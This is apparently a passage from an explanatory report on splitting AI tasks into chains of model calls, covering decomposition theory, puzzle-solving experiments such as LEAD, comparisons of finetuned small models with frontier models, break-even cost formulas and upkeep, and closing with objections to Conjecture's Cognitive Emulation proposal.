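Contract review is harder to divide than invoice processing, where only a short list of fields passes between the steps, because the meaning of one clause can depend on other parts of the contract. Suppose a component reads one clause at a time and flags the unfavourable ones. Page 2 might define "delivery" as the day the goods leave the factory, which changes the meaning of a penalty for late delivery on page 40. The program can send the definitions with every clause, but clause 12 may also override clause 9. Each call then needs most of the contract, so splitting gains little. There is also no fixed rule for turning 60 flagged clauses into advice on whether to sign.

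It also matters whether every part has to succeed. *Scaffolding is all you need* (2026), a blog post on the theory of such systems, distinguishes necessary steps from alternative attempts. If three necessary steps each succeed 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 73% of the time. If they are instead three independent attempts at the same task, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time, though the program still has to identify a successful one. The post recommends splitting a task into necessary steps only when the program can check each step and the method of combining them is stable. When a request is ambiguous, it recommends gathering more information before splitting the task.

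### Factored cognition

Ought, whose ideas Conjecture built on, studied dividing tasks among people before language models were good enough to do the work. Its approach, called factored cognition, splits a large question into many small ones, and each person answers one without seeing the rest. In an experiment published in 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time, without reading the whole review. They could expose some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of a few steps.

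Ought later applied the idea to language models. In 2023, Justin Reppert and colleagues ran chains on questions with known answers, found the step responsible for each failure, and rewrote or split that step. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% with a simpler program to 65%. These were early models, and a newer one might need less help. Locating the faulty step is still useful, and it is possible only because a chain's intermediate outputs are visible.

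### When splitting beats a direct answer

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, worked out when splitting a problem can help. Their system asks a model to divide a problem, solves the parts, and asks the model to merge the answers. If a part is still too hard, the system divides it again. When one part uses the answer to another, the system solves them in order.

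Let d be the probability that the model divides the problem correctly, m the probability that it merges the answers correctly, and p₁ to p_w the probabilities that it solves each of the w parts. Without any recovery from errors, the system succeeds with probability

d × m × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_w.

This can exceed u, the probability of solving the problem directly, only if d × m is greater than u, since multiplying by the other probabilities can only lower it. Each part must also be easier than the whole, so every p must be greater than u.

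These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the model solves a problem directly 80% of the time, divides it correctly 98% of the time, and merges the results correctly 98% of the time. If there are five parts and each is solved correctly 95% of the time, the divided version succeeds only 74% of the time. At 97% per part, it succeeds 82% of the time. If the direct answer were already right 97% of the time, dividing the problem would make things worse even if every part were solved perfectly, because the dividing and merging steps both succeed only 96% of the time.

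The researchers tested this with Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, on simple tasks such as joining one letter from each word in a list. When the model did the whole task at once, they sampled it repeatedly so that both methods used a similar amount of computation. With worked examples of the same task in the prompt, dividing the task began to do better at between 20 and 50 words. With examples of other tasks, it began to do better at between 10 and 20 words. On a task that required replacing each word with its length and reversing the list, it began to do better at between five and seven words. Ordinary code could do all of these tasks. The experiment shows that there is a length beyond which division does better, but that length would differ for other tasks and models.

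The system could sometimes recover from its mistakes. When the model referred to an earlier part in the wrong format, the program might send out a subtask such as "Reverse the following list:" with no list. In the merging step, the model could detect the gap and solve the problem directly, but only because that step received the original problem along with the partial answers.

### How finely to split

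Smaller steps are easier to train and check, but they add handovers and remove context. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a program reads an invoice with N lines, sending k lines per call. Each call has a probability j of a handover error, such as a skipped line. Each line has a probability w × k of being misread, since longer inputs are harder. The expected number of errors is then

N × (j/k + w × k),

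which is lowest when k = √(j/w). With 100 lines, j at 0.1% and w at 0.001%, the best choice is ten lines per call, for 0.02 errors per invoice. Sending one line at a time or all 100 at once would give five times as many.

Gómez and Sánchez tried fine splitting on their Spanish electricity invoices, using models from 2024 and earlier. Asking for each field separately was no more accurate overall than asking for the fields together, although it helped with some difficult fields. A developer could therefore ask for most fields together and ask separately only for the difficult ones.

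In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied the finest possible split, one move per call, on the puzzle Checkers Jumping. A row of 2n + 1 cells holds n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right, and an empty cell between them. The player must swap the two groups, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13. The researchers supplied the strategy, as in the million-move Tower of Hanoi run.

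Asking for one move per call usually worked better than asking for longer answers, but on large puzzles it failed almost every time. Most errors occurred on a few hard steps, where the model was wrong more than half the time. It usually dropped or added a checker when copying a long run of identical ones, much as the arithmetic executor had trouble with repeated digits. Voting can't correct an answer that is usually wrong, and later calls couldn't detect the mistake because they received only the current position.

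More context helped with these steps. On one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it started from that position. When it started two moves earlier and continued through the hard one, it got that move right every time. Pushkin and Abbé's method uses this effect as follows:

1. The program asks for the next move several times, in separate calls. If all the answers agree, it makes the move.
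2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The program discards any prediction that contradicts a move it has already made.
4. Each remaining prediction counts as a vote for the next move, and the program continues until one move leads by three votes.

| Model and puzzle size (n) | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
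|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The improvement required many more tokens per solution. For o4-mini on the size-13 puzzle, LEAD used about 7 million, compared with 1.5 million for voting. For GPT-5.2 at size 17, it used 43.5 million, compared with 2.1 million. Part of the reason was that the separate calls sometimes agreed on a wrong move, so the researchers had to increase the number of first-round answers to 70.

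An easier remedy may be to change the component's input. Pushkin and Abbé suggested numbering the checkers or the cells so that the model no longer has to copy a run of identical symbols, but they did not test this. They also found that the hard steps differed largely from model to model, so a second model might have got some of the failed steps right.

### The case for small specialists

In 2025, Peter Belcak and colleagues, mostly at the chip company Nvidia, argued that small models should handle most of the calls that AI agents make to language models. Most of these calls are narrow and repetitive, and a small model costs less to run and answers faster. They proposed recording the calls that a running system makes, finding the ones a small model could handle, and switching those to a small model. A firm that holds the model's weights can also keep the model unchanged, so earlier test results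 stay valid until the inputs change.

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested small models in a home-automation system that makes five kinds of model call. The models ran locally and were not finetuned for the job. Gemma4 26B, the best of them overall, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on most of the calls.

| Kind of call | Test cases | Gemma4 26B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
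|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what sort of request it is | 36 | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| Classify a request about a device | 28 | 96.4% | 92.9% |
| Choose the exact device commands | 116 | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Write code for the automation | 50 | 80.0% | 100% |

Only the difference in writing code was statistically significant, though Claude's lead on device commands came close. Writing code needed an expensive model more, but device commands accounted for 81% of the spending on hosted models because each prompt listed every device in the building.

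The researchers then tested three versions of the live system and excluded three requests affected by software faults from the results. When Claude made every call, the system handled 39 of the remaining 43 requests correctly. It also handled 39 correctly when Claude only planned and wrote code, at 28% of the cost. With small models throughout, it handled 35 correctly.

Some of the small models had a serious fault that their average accuracy didn't show. When a request named a device the building didn't have, Gemma4 E2B operated some other device 87% of the time. Constrained decoding wouldn't have prevented most such errors across the models tested, because 76% of the unwanted commands named a real device. A specialist therefore has to learn when to do nothing, and its tests must include requests it should refuse.

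### The case for one general model

A general model that handles a whole invoice can read the order and the contract in the same prompt. The designer doesn't have to predict which details a later step will need, and the model can recheck a total that looks inconsistent with the order. When a better model comes out, the firm can switch to it without retraining five components.

The puzzle results give some support to the first two advantages. GPT-5.2 did better on larger versions of Checkers Jumping when it chose how many moves to make in each call than when it made one move per call. But context can also do harm. In the summing experiments, a history of mistakes led to more mistakes. In the home-automation test, Claude was asked to light the living room when its door opened. It had the whole list of devices and still switched on every light in the house. The versions with small models correctly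 replied that the house had no door sensor.

### Specialists compared with frontier models

On several narrow tasks in 2026, finetuned small models were much more accurate than leading general models that had not been finetuned. Patel and colleagues tested both kinds on their 750 synthetic cheques. They also finetuned models on 4,000 insurance forms with 36 fields each and tested them on another 1,000. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) compared models at relation extraction, the task of identifying facts such as who works for which company.

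| Task and measure | Finetuned small model | Best commercial model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cheques, all four fields right | 88.9% (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | 45.4% (GPT-4.1) |
| Insurance forms, fields right | 92.7% (Qwen, 3 or 7 billion) | 76.8% (GPT-4.1) |
| Relation extraction, average F1 | 0.83 (Qwen, 0.5 billion) | 0.69 (GPT-5.4) |

Even before finetuning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model read 50.7% of the cheques without error, more than any commercial model. GPT-5 read 41.7% without error and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 14.8%. Most of Claude's errors were in dates, because it returned nearly everything on the cheque that looked like a date. On the insurance forms, the small models' advantage came almost entirely from nine tick-box fields. On ordinary text fields, the small and commercial models were about equal.

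These comparisons favour the specialists in one way, because the small models were trained on thousands of examples of what the test counted as correct, while the general models worked from instructions alone. Patel and colleagues tried five changes to GPT-4.1's instructions, including adding a few examples, but its accuracy on dates rose only from about 79% to 81%. Christou and Tsoumakas found that RoBERTa, an older type of model that doesn't generate text, also beat the leading general models once it was trained on the task. They concluded that this advantage came from adapting to the task and wasn't evidence that small models are inherently better.

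Patel and colleagues also did not test the commercial models on cheques from another source, where a general model should do best and where their own 3-billion-parameter model did badly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the gap on the original tasks may be smaller now.

Some tasks need more labelled examples than others. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) finetuned Laya, a small open model that chooses among listed options, to match Jev, a paid service for the same job. Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labelled examples on most of the four kinds of text they tried. On LIAR2, a set of political claims to fact-check, no number they tested was enough. They attributed this to information missing from the input, which more training can't supply.

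### The volume at which finetuning pays

Patel and colleagues calculate the total cost of a system as its development cost, plus a fixed monthly cost and a cost per document. Setting the totals for a specialist and a paid general model equal gives the monthly volume at which the specialist breaks even:

V = (D/T + F) / (a − s).

Here D is the specialist's development cost, T is the number of months it will run, F is its fixed monthly cost, a is the general model's cost per document, and s is the specialist's cost per document.

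Published break-even volumes can be very low. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) estimates that a fine-tuned model for reading radiology reports breaks even with GPT-4o, at its standard price, at about 900 reports a year. This assumes a one-off cost of about $6 for labelling 2,000 reports with GPT-4o and training one model. Including all the experiments needed to find a good training method raises the cost to $72 and the break-even volume to 10,500. Neither figure includes staff time, and adding a week of an engineer's work at $5,000 would raise the break-even volume to around 740,000 reports a year.

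Renting a graphics chip around the clock also saves money only if there is enough work for it. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that graded 10,000 transcripts a day on hardware costing $134 a day. It saved $3,480 a month compared with GPT-4o, which implies that GPT-4o cost about 2.5 cents per transcript. At that price, the specialized model would break even at around 5,400 transcripts a day, before any development cost. Its accuracy is less convincing because it passed all 53 test transcripts, so its 90.6% score on the pass-or-fail question is just the share that deserved to pass.

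At low volumes, the savings from using a small model hardly matter. In *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026), a small model saved $56 a year on 10,000 medical cases, costing $72 compared with $128 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Savings can be larger on longer documents. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) reports that leading models cost between 15 and 46 cents per contract, and that a specialist model cost less than any of them.

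A firm can also save money by using a cheap general model with no finetuning. In *From Small to Large* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.8% of medical questions correctly, 1.5 points below the best model, at a seventh of the price. Suppose the invoice firm spends $20,000 on a specialist model and runs it for three years on a chip that costs $550 a month. Ignoring other running costs, the specialist breaks even at about 110,000 invoices a month if the general model costs 1 cent per invoice, and at about 1.1 million if it costs a tenth of a cent.

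Accuracy can matter far more than these prices. The best specialist got about 43 more cheques in every 100 fully right than GPT-4.1, the best commercial model. If clerks catch the errors and each correction costs $1, the specialist saves around 43 cents per cheque, and the savings cover the $20,000 after about 46,000 cheques. A firm should therefore first test a general model on its own documents. If that model is as accurate as a specialist would be, only a very large volume can justify the training.

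### Upkeep

A specialist keeps costing money after deployment because its inputs change. Suppliers redesign their invoices, and the firm starts buying from new countries. Someone has to label recent examples to check whether the component still works, and retrain it if it doesn't.

Brom and Weigang tested ways of coping with such changes. In their tests, a component decided a case alone only when its confidence was above a threshold, which they chose to meet a promised accuracy on those cases. When changes in the inputs made the model worse, updating the threshold every period met the promised accuracy most often. An automatic retraining procedure missed the goal they had set in advance, though it avoided some needless retraining. Updating the threshold requires a steady supply of new labels, which a firm could take from the cases its clerks already handle.

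*Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (2026) notes that new releases can make a carefully chosen set of models a poor choice within months. The firm can't simply attach its old LoRA adapter to a new base model. It must train a new adapter and repeat the tests, including the 5,840 clean ones if the component belongs in a 100-step chain. If a program generates the training invoices, the firm can reuse them, and most of the work is in testing.

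The firm can also keep the old model as long as it works. Users of a hosted general model have less choice, because the provider may withdraw a version. They must then retest their prompts on its replacement, but they have nothing to retrain.

### Objections to Conjecture's proposal

Some readers who commented on Conjecture's 2023 proposal doubted that anyone could build such a system, at least in time to matter. One argued that it would be harder than building general AI by the usual route, and that it resembled AI from before deep learning, which had worked far less well. Another thought the company was about seven years too late. A third objected that dividing a system into parts doesn't automatically make it understandable or robust, so the company would have to show that a particular design was both.

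The comparison with older rule-based AI is only partly fair, because Conjecture planned to use neural networks for the parts that people can't write as rules. But people would still have to work out how to divide human reasoning into steps. The most reliable chains so far have followed procedures that people already knew, such as long addition and the Tower of Hanoi.

In *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*, three readers asked for examples of the building blocks of Cognitive Emulation (CoEm) and of an experiment that would belong to the programme. They also asked whether CoEm could compete with ordinary large models. Conjecture replied that it planned to answer such questions in a post within a couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether it still intended to, and received no answer in that discussion.

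After the 2024 roadmap, Leahy answered a related objection from a reader, who pointed out that developers often give up understanding of a system to make it more capable. Leahy said that choosing systems nobody understands is a political decision, and that the problem was one of governance. He described the programme as a way to keep AI below general or superhuman intelligence. On that view, Cognitive Emulation could be worth building even if it were less capable than its rivals, but governments would have to restrain developers who chose the more capable systems.
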